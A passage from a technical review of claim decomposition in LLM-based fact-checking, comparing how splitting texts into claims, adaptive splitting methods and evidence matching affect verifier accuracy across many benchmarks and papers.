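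GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became stricter with FActScore claims on the same answers. It passed 47 supported answers instead of 78 and flagged 58 unsupported ones instead of 44. Splitting can therefore act like a change of threshold, making one checker more lenient and another stricter. A comparison at a single threshold, here 0.5, can't fully separate this effect from a real improvement in telling supported texts from unsupported ones.

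### Longer and shorter texts

According to the formula, splitting should help more as texts become more complex. Hu and colleagues tested this by adding to each WiCE item the sentences that came before it in the Wikipedia article. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy without splitting fell from 80.01% to 55.52%. Splitting now helped with all three prompts, but by one point at most. The researchers kept the original labels, which describe only the last sentence. If the evidence doesn't support one of the added sentences, the label is wrong, so mislabelled items may explain part of the drop.

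A test on shortened FELM answers supports the formula more clearly. The researchers broke the answers into single claims and then ran the usual extraction prompts on them. Splitting the full answers had changed MiniCheck's balanced accuracy by +2.1, +2.0 and −0.6 points, depending on the prompt. Splitting the single claims changed it by −1.3, −1.0 and −3.1 points, a worse result for all three prompts, as the formula predicts.

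The third experiment varied complexity and the number of claims together. The researchers joined annotated sentences from BingChat into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and told GPT-4o to split each text into a specified number of claims. The table gives F1 for some combinations.

| Sentences in the text | No splitting | 3 claims | 6 claims | 9 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
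| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

For a single sentence, F1 falls with every increase shown in the number of claims. For longer texts, it rises and then falls, and for nine-sentence texts it ends where it began. This pattern would be expected if simpler claims help but noise grows with the number of claims. F1 can't be compared between rows, because it depends on the share of supported texts, and a longer text is more likely to contain a false sentence. The top row also exaggerates the harm of extracting more claims, because the instruction forces the extractor to find nine claims in a sentence that may contain only two.

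### Earlier studies that disagreed

These experiments were meant to explain conflicting results in earlier papers. Kamoi and colleagues had reported that splitting improved off-the-shelf entailment models on several datasets. Their Wikipedia sentences seem well suited to splitting, since 55% of those in the development set were only partly supported by the evidence. According to Hu and colleagues, a second dataset paper, *FELM* (Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that splitting raised accuracy when ChatGPT was the verifier and lowered it when GPT-4 was.

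The following year, *MiniCheck* tested splitting on a benchmark of ten datasets, using the WiCE prompt and the any-claim rule. One dataset already consisted of atomic facts, so the researchers left it unsplit. The table shows average balanced accuracy, in percent. For the last column, the researchers left the texts unsplit and used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each dataset. They did not tune GPT-4.

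| Verifier | No splitting | Splitting | No splitting, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-CV | 62.1 | 58.8 | 71.3 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 64.6 | 69.4 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.6 | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7 | 73.2 | 73.7 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 | – |

Splitting hurt the weakest verifier, SummaC-CV, the most, which contradicts the rule that weak verifiers benefit from it. GPT-4 gained slightly on average but fell from 80.4% to 77.6% on the WiCE dataset. For all seven verifiers with a tuned threshold, tuning helped more than splitting did. The comparison is not quite fair to splitting, because nobody tuned the thresholds for the split texts. Still, a developer who sees a small gain from splitting should check whether a better threshold would produce the same gain without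 splitting.

Errors in the benchmark's labels may also have lowered the scores for splitting. Zhang and colleagues examined 644 multi-sentence items from the benchmark, leaving out the dataset built on CNN news summaries. In 40% of the items that people had labelled faithful, all five models flagged at least one sentence. A manual check of 28 of those sentences found 22 to be unfaithful. A checker that caught these errors would lose points. But such items are a small part of a test set of about 13,000, so they probably don't explain the whole result.

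### Newer verifiers

Splitting still helps weaker verifiers in 2026, although not all of them. The best evidence comes from *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which looked for factual errors in peer-review comments on scientific papers. GPT-5.5 rewrote each comment as explicit premises without seeing the paper. A verifier then scored each premise, and the lowest score became the comment's score.

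The table covers 6,466 comments on natural language processing papers, and 308 of the comments contained an error. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a comment with an error scores lower than one without, as a percentage, so random guessing gives 50. AUROC uses no threshold, so a checker can't improve it just by becoming stricter or more lenient. Jev and Kev-27B are decision models, which return the probability that a statement is true of a document and generate no text.

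| Verifier | Whole comment | Separate premises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53.7 | 62.4 |
| Kev-27B | 54.3 | 63.0 |
| Jev | 49.9 | 63.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 59.5 | 54.0 |

Splitting comments into claims brought three weaker verifiers up to the level of GPT-5.5 and made no significant difference to GPT-5.5 itself. But GPT-5.5 needed reasoning to verify well, and scored only 49.3 on whole comments with reasoning switched off.

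MiniCheck-7B got worse because it rejected too many correct premises. Excluding premises that say the paper omits something, it scored 25.5% of the correct ones below 0.3, compared with 11.2% for Jev. If these low scores were independent, a comment with three such premises would get at least one low score 59% of the time with MiniCheck-7B and 30% of the time with Jev. Splitting therefore helps a verifier that is weak on whole texts only if the verifier is reliable on single claims.

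The median comment had only 17 words, so length can't be the main reason for the gains. Many comments imply their claims without stating them. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" implies that the paper reports no such test. GPT-5.5 turned these implications into statements, so the weaker verifiers benefited from a stronger model's reading of the comment as well as from smaller claims. Some much cheaper models could also write these statements without clearly lowering performance, but using weaker ones lowered it by 2 to 6 points.

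Extraction noise could also remove the benefit. On reviews of machine learning papers, Jev scored 61.2 on whole comments and 60.8 on premises written with the original prompt. Revising the prompt to leave out premises the reviewer had not stated raised the score to 68.7. This test had only 216 comments, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also found that the extractor affects accuracy. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained to split claims reached an average balanced accuracy of 71.37% over six settings, the best overall result among the methods compared.

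*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared checking medical answers as atomic claims with checking them as "snippets", groups of related clauses such as a test result and its interpretation. The verifiers judged both from their own knowledge. When automatically extracted snippets replaced atomic claims, GPT-5.4's F1 on false content rose from 0.321 to 0.429, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 0.316 to 0.235. This fits the idea that a stronger verifier needs less splitting, but the two scores cover different units, and F1 is affected by the share of units that are false.

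On MedHallu, a separate set of medical answers, both methods judged the same whole answers. GPT-5.4 again did better with snippets, the larger units, and Llama-3.3-70B did worse. But Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the six verifiers, also improved with snippets, from 0.471 to 0.533, so a verifier's overall strength is not a reliable guide to which claim size suits it.

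## Deciding whether and how finely to split

No single claim size suits every verifier and every text, so several research groups adjust the size. Some learn from a verifier's output how finely to split. Others estimate how complex a sentence is and leave simple ones whole.

### Measuring the size of a claim

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure a claim by the number of separate facts it contains:

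$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of atomic facts}).$$

Despite the name, a higher atomicity means a larger claim. A single fact has atomicity 0, and the bridge answer, which contains four facts, has atomicity 2. Splitting a claim into equal halves lowers its atomicity by one. Lu and colleagues assign −1 to partly trivial fragments, such as "String exists" from a sentence about a poetry collection.

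To test the effect of size, they took hand-labelled facts from the FActScore biographies and merged them in pairs, repeatedly, into claims of up to 16 facts. A merged claim counts as true only if every fact in it is true. They then measured the verifier's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False":

$$\text{confidence} = |P(\text{True}) - P(\text{False})|.$$

The claim size at which confidence peaked varied by verifier. With retrieved evidence, Llama-3-8B was most confident about single facts, while a three-billion-parameter T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four facts. The prompt also mattered, since Llama-3-8B's confidence peaked at four facts when it was given no evidence. An extractor that always splits down to single facts therefore can't give every verifier the claim size at which its confidence peaks.

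### Learning when to stop

Lu and colleagues want the splitting policy that leads to the most correct verdicts. They write this as a two-level optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\{c_j\},\,\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(Y_i=\textstyle\bigwedge_j V(c_j)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'} f(\{c_j\},\pi'),\quad \{c_j\}\sim D(C_i\mid\pi).$$

Here $C_i$ is a text with the true label $Y_i$, $D$ is the model that splits it, and $V$ is the verifier. The symbol $\bigwedge$ means that the text passes only if all its claims pass. The upper-level problem is to find the claims $c_j$ that give the most correct verdicts. The lower-level problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that scores best on those claims, as measured by a function $f$. Neither problem can be solved alone, because the claims depend on the policy and the best policy depends on how the verifier handles the claims.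 An exact solution is computationally infeasible, so Lu and colleagues approximate one with reinforcement learning, in a method they call dynamic decomposition.

1. The list starts with the original text as its only claim.
2. A small neural network, the policy, receives a numerical summary of the list and outputs "split" or "stop" for the next claim. The summary also reflects how close the last split came to trivial statements such as "this person exists".
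3. After "split", a language model divides the claim into two of roughly equal size, which join the back of the queue. Larger claims therefore come first, and the pieces stay similar in size.
4. During training, the verifier scores the two new claims. The reward is their average confidence minus the verifier's confidence in the claim they came from.
5. The process ends when the policy has output "stop" for every claim on the list.

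If the verifier's confidence is 0.4 in a claim, and 0.7 and 0.5 in its two halves, the halves average 0.6 and the reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Training makes rewarded decisions more likely by updating the policy, which has 4.73 million parameters, while the splitting model and the verifier stay fixed.

The baselines were the FActScore and WiCE prompts, a third prompt called R-ND, and a version of the FActScore prompt that splits even single facts. On claims with two or four facts, dynamic decomposition raised confidence by 0.07 over the baselines' average. The average accuracy gain of 0.12 that Lu and colleagues report applies only to claims written by Perplexity AI, a chatbot that searches the web. On ChatGPT's claims, confidence rose by about 0.08, but accuracy was about 0.11 below the baselines' average. Across both sources, accuracy hardly changed.

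### When the verifier is confident and wrong

The reward uses confidence instead of accuracy because newly split claims have no human labels. Lu and colleagues justify this with a correlation of 0.88 between the two across verifiers, sources and claim sizes. But a correlation across settings doesn't guarantee that raising confidence within one setting makes the verdicts more accurate.

Suppose a verifier gives the claim "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost half the estimate" a 60% probability of being true and a 40% probability of being false. Its confidence is the difference, 0.2. After the claim is split, the verifier gives each half a 90% probability of being true, so its confidence rises to 0.8 and the policy earns a reward of 0.6. The claim about the estimate is false, but the policy would have earned the same reward if the verifier had given that claim a 90% probability of being false.

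Lu and colleagues attribute the ChatGPT result to a verifier too weak for those claims, which are more complex and cite no sources. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the new policy made the checker more lenient. With one verification prompt, all four baselines scored exactly 0.835 on ChatGPT's four-fact claims, and three of the four scored 0.392 on Perplexity AI's. These identical scores suggest that the checker rejected every claim, in which case 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims and 39.2% of the Perplexity AI claims were false. Dynamic decomposition lowered the ChatGPT score to 0.750 and raised the Perplexity AI score to 0.464. Greater leniency would explain both changes, because accepting more claims would reduce accuracy when most are false and increase it when most are true.

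A later paper, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, also found leniency when it applied dynamic decomposition to the long BingChat answers. The method produced fewer than two claims per answer. It passed 93.69% of the supported answers but caught only 8.02% of the unsupported ones.

### Training the extractor with labels

Dynamic decomposition learns when to split but doesn't change how the splitting model writes claims. The DAD system in *Distill and Align* trains the claim extractor, a Llama model with eight billion parameters. In one call per sentence, the extractor selects the checkable part, adds missing context, names relations such as cause or time order, and writes the claims.

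The extractor first learns to imitate about 13,700 examples written by a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. It then goes through reinforcement learning on about 2,300 human-labelled sentences. During this second stage, the extractor writes eight versions of each list, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score is the sum of three parts, each between 0 and 1.

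- **Format** checks that a program can read the list.
- **Verifier accuracy** compares the verdict with the human label. MiniCheck-7B gives each claim a probability of being supported, and $\bar{p}$ is the geometric mean of these probabilities. With a label $\ell$ of 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported, the reward is $1-(\bar{p}-\ell)^2$.
- **Claim quality** comes from a larger model with a checklist. It asks, for example, whether a claim names its subjects and contains enough detail for a search.

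The label removes the incentive to be confidently wrong. If an unsupported sentence gets $\bar{p} = 0.9$, the reward is 0.19, compared with 0.99 for $\bar{p} = 0.1$. But the checklist scores claims one at a time, so it can't penalise a list for leaving something out. Only the accuracy reward can penalise an omission, and only if the omission makes the verdict worse.

The extractor split less when the researchers trained it without the imitation stage or the checklist. On FELM, the average number of claims per answer fell from 5.05 to 3.40 and F1 fell from 68.57% to 64.94%, although F1 rose on biographies. Rewarding only the verifier's accuracy thus fitted the extractor to the training texts and made it worse on others.

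The full system reached an average F1 of 71.75%, 1.99 points above the VeriScore prompt, 6.24 above the FActScore prompt and 5.84 above dynamic decomposition. The paper calls this measure macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts, but that can't be right for every test set. On BingChat, dynamic decomposition catches only 8.02% of unsupported answers, so its macro-F1 can be at most 57.4%, yet the paper reports 67.60%. Balanced accuracy is a safer basis for comparison, so the table gives that in percent, with the four biography settings averaged.

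| Extractor | Biographies | FELM | BingChat | Claims per input, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 79.1 | 56.4 | 55.5 | 8.1 |
| Same model without training | 74.6 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 7.8 |
| VeriScore prompt | 76.4 | 59.6 | 52.2 | 8.3 |
| FActScore prompt | 70.4 | 53.9 | 50.2 | 22.9 |
| Dynamic decomposition | 70.5 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 1.7 |

Training improved the extractor by more than four points on biographies, the kind of text it had trained on, but did not clearly improve it on other kinds of text. The comparison with dynamic decomposition is also uneven, because that method kept its original verifier, Llama-3-8B, while the other rows use MiniCheck-7B. When the researchers paired DAD with a verifier it had not trained with, it still had a higher F1 than the untrained extractor in five of six settings.

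In the error analysis, one composite claim passed on partial evidence. The text stated that Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons, where he received three high honours in his postgraduate studies, and DAD left this as one claim. The evidence showed that he was a Fellow of the college and had received three high honours, but not that he had studied there. The verifier still accepted the claim. A finer split would have isolated the word "attended", although the human label is debatable, according to the paper.

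Splitting doesn't always fix such errors. Another text said that the footballer Mauro Icardi was on loan from Paris Saint-Germain "and the Argentina national team". DAD put the national team in a separate claim, but the verifier still accepted it, even though national teams don't lend players.

### Splitting only the complex sentences

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence's structure to decide whether to split it. A language model lists the pairs of entities that the sentence explicitly connects, such as a person and a date. Each pair becomes a link in a graph whose points are the entities. The graph's diameter is the number of links between its two most distant points. If the graph is in one piece and its diameter is at most three, the verifier judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it judges each pair separately.

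In the bridge answer, the bridge connects to 1932, the eight years and the cost, and the cost connects to the estimate. The longest path, from 1932 through the bridge and the cost to the estimate, has three links, so ElementCheck would leave the sentence whole. If the model also listed "work" as a point between the bridge and the eight years, the longest path would have four links and ElementCheck would split the sentence. The decision can depend on a small choice in extraction, and it ignores how easily a verifier might miss "half".

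For a complex sentence, the verifier uses the full sentence as context when labeling each pair as supported, refuted or lacking evidence. One refuted pair is enough to refute the sentence. If some pairs lack evidence, the system groups them, rewrites them as fuller claims, and runs a new search for each claim.

Wang and colleagues compared the graph rule with other ways of choosing which sentences to split, using 5,020 labelled sentences from 380 long answers. GPT-4o-mini first judged every sentence both whole and pair by pair. Each rule then chose 37.13% of the sentences to receive the pair-by-pair verdict. The language-model rules chose the sentences that a model rated most complex. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, first for supported against unsupported and then with "refuted" and "lacking evidence" as separate classes.

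| Rule for choosing sentences | Two classes | Three classes | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 66.07 | 46.70 | 0 |
| GPT-5 rating | 65.73 | 46.86 | 2.5 million |
| GPT-4o-mini rating | 64.46 | 46.41 | 0.9 million |
| Random choice, sentence length or number of entities | 65.13–65.67 | 45.37–46.29 | 0 |

The graph rule matched GPT-5 without using tokens on the decision, although building the graph also takes computation. But it beat random choice by less than one point, so this test gives little evidence that graph structure identifies the sentences that need splitting.

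The rule is more useful for saving work. In the full system with GPT-4o-mini, it cut the share of sentences that needed a second round of checking from 58.6% to 21.4%, while balanced accuracy rose from 70.5% to 71.3%. However, uniform splitting was about as accurate with two classes. On 2,468 sentences that both systems covered, ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%, and the difference was not significant. With three classes, ElementCheck was clearly better, at 57.1% against 51.8%.

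### What each method needs

The methods can't be ranked by their scores, because the experiments used different texts, evidence and verifiers. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, adds that claim-level results from different splitting policies are not directly interchangeable. The methods' requirements are easier to compare.

| | Dynamic decomposition | DAD | ElementCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
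| Human labels for training | None | About 2,300 sentences | None |
| Access to the verifier | Probabilities, during training | Probabilities, during training | Verdicts only |
| Extra calls when checking | One for each split | None beyond one extraction call per sentence | Graph extraction, and new searches for unclear pairs |
| Comparison with unsplit text | Confidence only | None | Single sentences |

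A developer who can see only a verifier's verdicts could use ElementCheck but could not train either of the other two methods as described. A developer without labels could train dynamic decomposition but would need some labelled texts to check whether higher confidence had also brought higher accuracy.

None of the three experiments compares the method's accuracy with that of checking whole texts end to end. ElementCheck comes closest, with a balanced accuracy of 71.3% against 64.7% for judging each sentence directly. Its second round of search may explain much of that gain, because removing that round with the graph rule switched off lowered balanced accuracy from 70.5% to 55.3%.

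### Tests against one-pass checking

Splitting every text often makes little difference. *FaithLens* (2025) tested ten detectors on 12 datasets, using GPT-4.1 to split the claims and the any-claim rule to combine the verdicts. The changes in average macro-F1 ranged from a loss of 0.2 points for GPT-5.2 to a gain of 0.5 for GPT-4o and AlignScore. Such averages can hide gains on some texts and losses on others, so a good rule for choosing which texts to split would help.

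Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) tested a trained splitter against one-pass checking in *DecomposeRL*. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, writes questions about a claim, answers them from the evidence and gives a verdict. One of its training rewards is based on removing each answer in turn to see whether the verdict changes. A question is penalised if removing its answer makes a wrong verdict correct, which discourages splits that mislead the verifier.

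The trained splitter averaged 86.3% balanced accuracy on nine benchmarks that the paper classes as in-domain, meaning close to the training data. The original Qwen model scored 83.7% with a prompt that asked only for a verdict. Eight other splitting methods on the same model did worse than this simple prompt, scoring between 75.2% and 81.9%. On two benchmarks the paper classes as out-of-domain, the trained splitter scored 69.8% and the simple prompt 63.7%, but a one-pass prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning reached 68.5%. The paper lists one of these two benchmarks, LLM-AggreFact, as a source of training data, so these scores don't purely reflect performance on unfamiliar material.

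The splitter was trained on 5,464 claims, while the one-pass prompts used the model without further training. When trained with labels for only a tenth of those claims, the splitter still scored 84.6% and 69.7%. The gain could come from better splitting or from the training in fact-checking. The main comparison does not include the same model trained on the same claims to give a single verdict, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

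## Matching each claim to its own evidence

Splitting a text into claims also changes how a checker looks for evidence, because it must search the source for evidence about each one. The benefit of checking claim by claim may come from this search rather than from the claims being smaller. If so, listing claims without looking up evidence for each one should help very little.

### CLATTER

Eliav and colleagues designed CLATTER for a language model that already has the source in its prompt. A single prompt instructs the model to work through three steps.

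1. Split the text into sub-claims.
2. For each sub-claim, look for a passage in the source that confirms or disproves it, and quote the passage. Label the sub-claim "supported", "contradicted" or, if no such passage exists, "neutral".
3. Accept the text only if the source supports every sub-claim.

In their example, a text says that charity can be wrong when it has the wrong intentions or perpetuates dependency. The model finds a passage about dependency but nothing about intentions, so it rejects the text. To check the bridge answer, the model would have to quote "twice the estimate" next to the claim about half the estimate, which would make the error easy to see.

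Because all this happens in one call, the model has the full text while it judges each part, so an unclear pronoun in a claim does less harm than in a pipeline. A single call also avoids the separate searches that add retrieval noise, a term in Hu and colleagues' trade-off formula, although the model can still miss a passage.

The experiment used three datasets of text written by language models. ClaimVerify contains sentences from AI search engines and the pages they cite, LFQA-Verification contains answers to open questions, and TofuEval contains summaries of interviews. Eliav and colleagues took 250 supported and 250 unsupported items from each, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. They tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and four ordinary models. In the plain prompt, they asked only whether the document supports everything in the text,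 and they also told the ordinary models to think step by step. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Models and prompt | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, plain prompt | 70.9 | 83.0 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Reasoning, CLATTER | 76.1 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 80.1 |
| Ordinary, plain prompt | 69.3 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 75.6 |
| Ordinary, CLATTER | 74.2 | 82.2 | 76.2 | 77.5 |

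CLATTER raised accuracy by an average of 3.76 points for the reasoning models and 1.93 for the ordinary ones. But all four ordinary models got worse on TofuEval, with Qwen-Plus losing 7.2 points. Among the reasoning models, those that were more accurate with the plain prompt gained less. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini started at more than 79% on average and gained 1.0 and 3.1 points, while DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B started at about 73% and gained more than 5.

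The researchers also tried a prompt that has the model write questions about the text, answer them once from the text and once from the source, and compare the answers. It raised the reasoning models' average to 78.3%, a gain about half as large as CLATTER's. But it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 76.0% to 68.6%, so a structured procedure can also hurt a model that carries it out badly.

### Which instruction produces the gain

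To find out which parts of CLATTER matter, Eliav and colleagues added its instructions one at a time. In the first version, the model splits the text and labels each part "supported" or "not supported". The next version replaces "not supported" with "contradicted" and "neutral". The full version also requires a quotation from the source. The first three columns of the table give the average accuracy of all eight models, and the last two give the average accuracy across the datasets for each kind of model.

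| Prompt | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.00 | 82.62 | 68.75 | 74.5 | 73.8 |
| With splitting | 71.12 | 80.50 | 68.25 | 75.3 | 71.3 |
| With three labels | 73.12 | 79.50 | 72.25 | 76.3 | 73.6 |
| With quotations | 74.50 | 83.12 | 71.62 | 76.8 | 76.0 |

Splitting alone made almost no difference on ClaimVerify and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. It reduced accuracy by 0.8 points on average across all three, while the full prompt raised it by 2.3 points over the plain one, so the whole net gain came from the later additions. Ordinary models lost 2.4 points from splitting and did better than with the plain prompt only after both additions. Reasoning models gained 0.8 points from splitting and another 1.6 from the additions.

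No version in the ablation asked for quotations without splitting, so the ablation doesn't show that splitting is unnecessary. A model might find better quotations when it looks for evidence on one small claim at a time, as Eliav and colleagues suggest, or it might do equally well if it had to quote evidence for the text as a whole. The final version also adds an instruction to check combinations of facts as well as single ones. That instruction probably contributed little, since the models never found a contradiction this way in the cases the researchers read by hand.

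The ablation used only 100 items per dataset. On TofuEval, the eight models averaged 68.75% with the plain prompt on those items, but about 76.8% on the 500 items of the main experiment. Because the two samples differed by eight points, it is risky to interpret changes of one or two points, even though the ablation tested all the prompts on the same items.

The third label may help because choosing between "contradicted" and "neutral" requires a model to account for the possibility of missing evidence, which it can skip if the only question is whether the text seems right. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on claims about court opinions, with the full opinion in the prompt. Six labelled more than 90% of the claims correctly. The main remaining difficulty was recognising that the opinion contained no evidence either way, while contradictions were easier to recognise.

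### How well the models found evidence

Eliav and colleagues also read the reasoning two of the models wrote for 20 texts from ClaimVerify and 20 from TofuEval. They counted a sub-claim's evidence as correct if the passage justified the right label, or if the model found no evidence and there was none.

| | DeepSeek-R1, plain | DeepSeek-R1, CLATTER | QwQ-32B, plain | QwQ-32B, CLATTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
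| Sub-claims per text | 1.55 | 2.97 | 1.67 | 2.95 |
| Texts with nothing left out | 90% | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Sub-claims with correct evidence | 72% | 97% | 68% | 98% |
| Sub-claims with the correct label | 85% | 90% | 90% | 99% |

The models split some texts even without instructions, but CLATTER nearly doubled the number of sub-claims. The evidence improved the most, and Eliav and colleagues suggest that this explains the more accurate labels. But the measure scores missing evidence the same as wrong evidence, so a model that labeled a sub-claim correctly without citing a passage would lose points. Part of the improvement could therefore come from models citing evidence they were already using.

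Better evidence also didn't always lead to better verdicts. On ClaimVerify, DeepSeek-R1 found correct evidence for 95% of sub-claims with CLATTER, up from 72%, but the share with the correct label fell from 95% to 87%. In the ablation, the instruction to quote the source lowered average accuracy by 1.0 points for QwQ-32B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-R1. The manual analysis covered only 20 texts per dataset, and two of the researchers graded their own method. It is still good evidence that models follow the instruction to cite passages, but much weaker evidence that the citations cause the gain in accuracy.

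### Searching for the parts but judging the whole

A checker that has to search for evidence can search for parts of a text separately and still give one verdict on the whole text. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, tested this on claims involving numbers or dates, taken from fact-checking websites. They searched about 166,000 pieces of web evidence using either the whole claim or several smaller queries, and compared the two approaches. Either way, a classifier received the whole claim with the top three results and labelled the claim true, false or conflicting (partly true and partly false).

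The table shows the results on about 2,500 test claims. The last row is an upper bound, because a model wrote those queries after reading the fact-checker's published article, which a real checker would not have.

| Source of the search queries | Relevant evidence found in the top ten results | Macro-F1 | F1 on conflicting claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole claim | 32% | 55.3 | 31.0 | 66.5% |
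| ClaimDecomp questions | 32% | 56.5 | 35.8 | 64.6% |
| ProgramFC sub-claims | 31% | 56.6 | 37.2 | 65.7% |
| Small model trained to write queries | 31% | 57.3 | 37.0 | 66.3% |
| Fact-checker's article | 54% | 58.9 | 50.3 | 66.5% |

The three realistic methods raised macro-F1 by one to two points, but only the small trained model's gain was statistically significant. They did not raise accuracy or find a larger share of the relevant evidence in the top ten results. Most of the improvement was on conflicting claims, plausibly because searching with the whole claim tends to return similar pages, while its true and false parts may need different ones.

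The queries based on the articles found far more relevant evidence, but partly because V and colleagues had used the same queries to collect the evidence that counts as relevant in their benchmark. Better search also had only a limited effect on the verdicts. Even when the classifier received the collected evidence directly, its macro-F1 was 59.1, compared with 50.7 without evidence. V and colleagues think the classifier handles numbers poorly, which limits the benefit of better evidence.

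Some claims need evidence on a point they never mention. An example in the prompt for writing queries is the claim that Narendra Modi broke election rules by speaking at a rally in Howrah on April 6. The rules forbid campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote, but Howrah voted on April 10, so the claim is false. A checker that splits the claim into its stated facts would search for Modi, the rally and the date, but might never look up when Howrah voted.

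A verifier can find the right page and still misjudge the claim. In the error analysis of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, the verifier sometimes accepted outdated or ambiguous web evidence. These errors are likely when a claim's truth changes over time, as with claims about who holds an office.

The evidence can also be too short. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) compared models that cited single sentences, paragraphs or several paragraphs, with the total amount of cited text held constant. Citation quality was lowest for single sentences and highest for paragraphs. The study tested models that write answers, but a checker faces a similar problem. A checker that pairs each claim with only the best-matching sentence would reject the correct claim about the eight years of work on the bridge, because the evidence for that claim is in two sentences.

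### Evidence that people matched by hand

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues used evidence chosen by people instead of search. They collected 399 rumours that Twitter users posted during five breaking news events, along with news articles published within two days of each event. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, which the researchers checked by hand. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the shortest passages that justified the label.

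Suppose a rumour has the sub-claims $s_1,\dots,s_m$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_m$. $E_C$ is all the evidence for the rumour, and $E_j$ is the set of passages that annotators marked for $s_j$. The researchers compared two ways of presenting this material to Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model:

$$\text{repeated: } \{(s_j,\,E_C,\,y_j)\}_{j=1}^m \qquad\qquad \text{aligned: } \{(s_j,\,E_j,\,y_j)\}_{j=1}^m$$

With repeated evidence, the full set of articles follows every sub-claim. With aligned evidence, each sub-claim comes with only its own passages. In both cases, the model also sees the original rumour and decides whether it is true or false. The researchers left out unverified rumours, leaving about 274. They also ran versions without the labels $y_j$.

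| Evidence | Sub-claim labels | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence, no splitting | None | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Repeated | Correct | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Aligned | Correct | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Repeated | None | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Aligned | None | 0.549 | 0.622 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps when each sub-claim has its own evidence and a reliable label. Giving each sub-claim its own evidence raised F1 by 0.063, which was statistically significant. Repeating the same evidence for every sub-claim raised it by 0.023, which was not. But in both conditions the model also received the correct answer for every sub-claim, which it did not get when the claim was left unsplit. The gain therefore shows what splitting can achieve after someone has already checked each part correctly.

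Without the labels, aligned evidence gave an F1 of 0.549, lower than repeated evidence or no splitting. But both split versions had balanced accuracy one or two points above the unsplit version. By either measure, matching the evidence to the sub-claims brought no clear benefit on its own, even though people had done the matching. Adding the correct labels raised F1 by 0.078 when the evidence was aligned and by only 0.006 when it was repeated.

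The study also applies a looser standard of truth than hallucination detection does. One rumour reported that a Germanwings jet with 148 people on board had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The plane was carrying 150, so the annotators marked that sub-claim false, but the rumour as a whole counts as true because its main points were right. A hallucination detector should flag the same sentence. This tolerance for minor errors may also be one reason why the model scored only 0.627 even with every sub-claim correctly labelled.

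Two other datasets had no hand-matched evidence, so the researchers tested only repeated evidence without labels. F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725 on COVID-Fact, a change that was not significant, and from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact. Each MMM-Fact claim comes with six to ten sources, and repeating them after every sub-claim makes the prompt very long. The researchers cut off prompts at 40,960 tokens, so the drop on MMM-Fact may come from prompt length or missing text rather than from splitting the claims. CLATTER avoids this problem by including the source once and having the model point to the relevant passages.

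### Predicted labels and abstention

A real checker has to predict the sub-claim labels, and some predictions will be wrong. Akhter and colleagues predicted them with Qwen3-14B and with a graph neural network, a smaller model that they trained on the links between tweets and news articles. The table shows how well Qwen3-14B then judged the whole rumours, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Source of the labels | Aligned evidence, macro-F1 | Repeated evidence, macro-F1 |
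|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.596 ± 0.036 | 0.434 ± 0.044 |
| Graph neural network | 0.584 ± 0.120 | 0.442 ± 0.049 |

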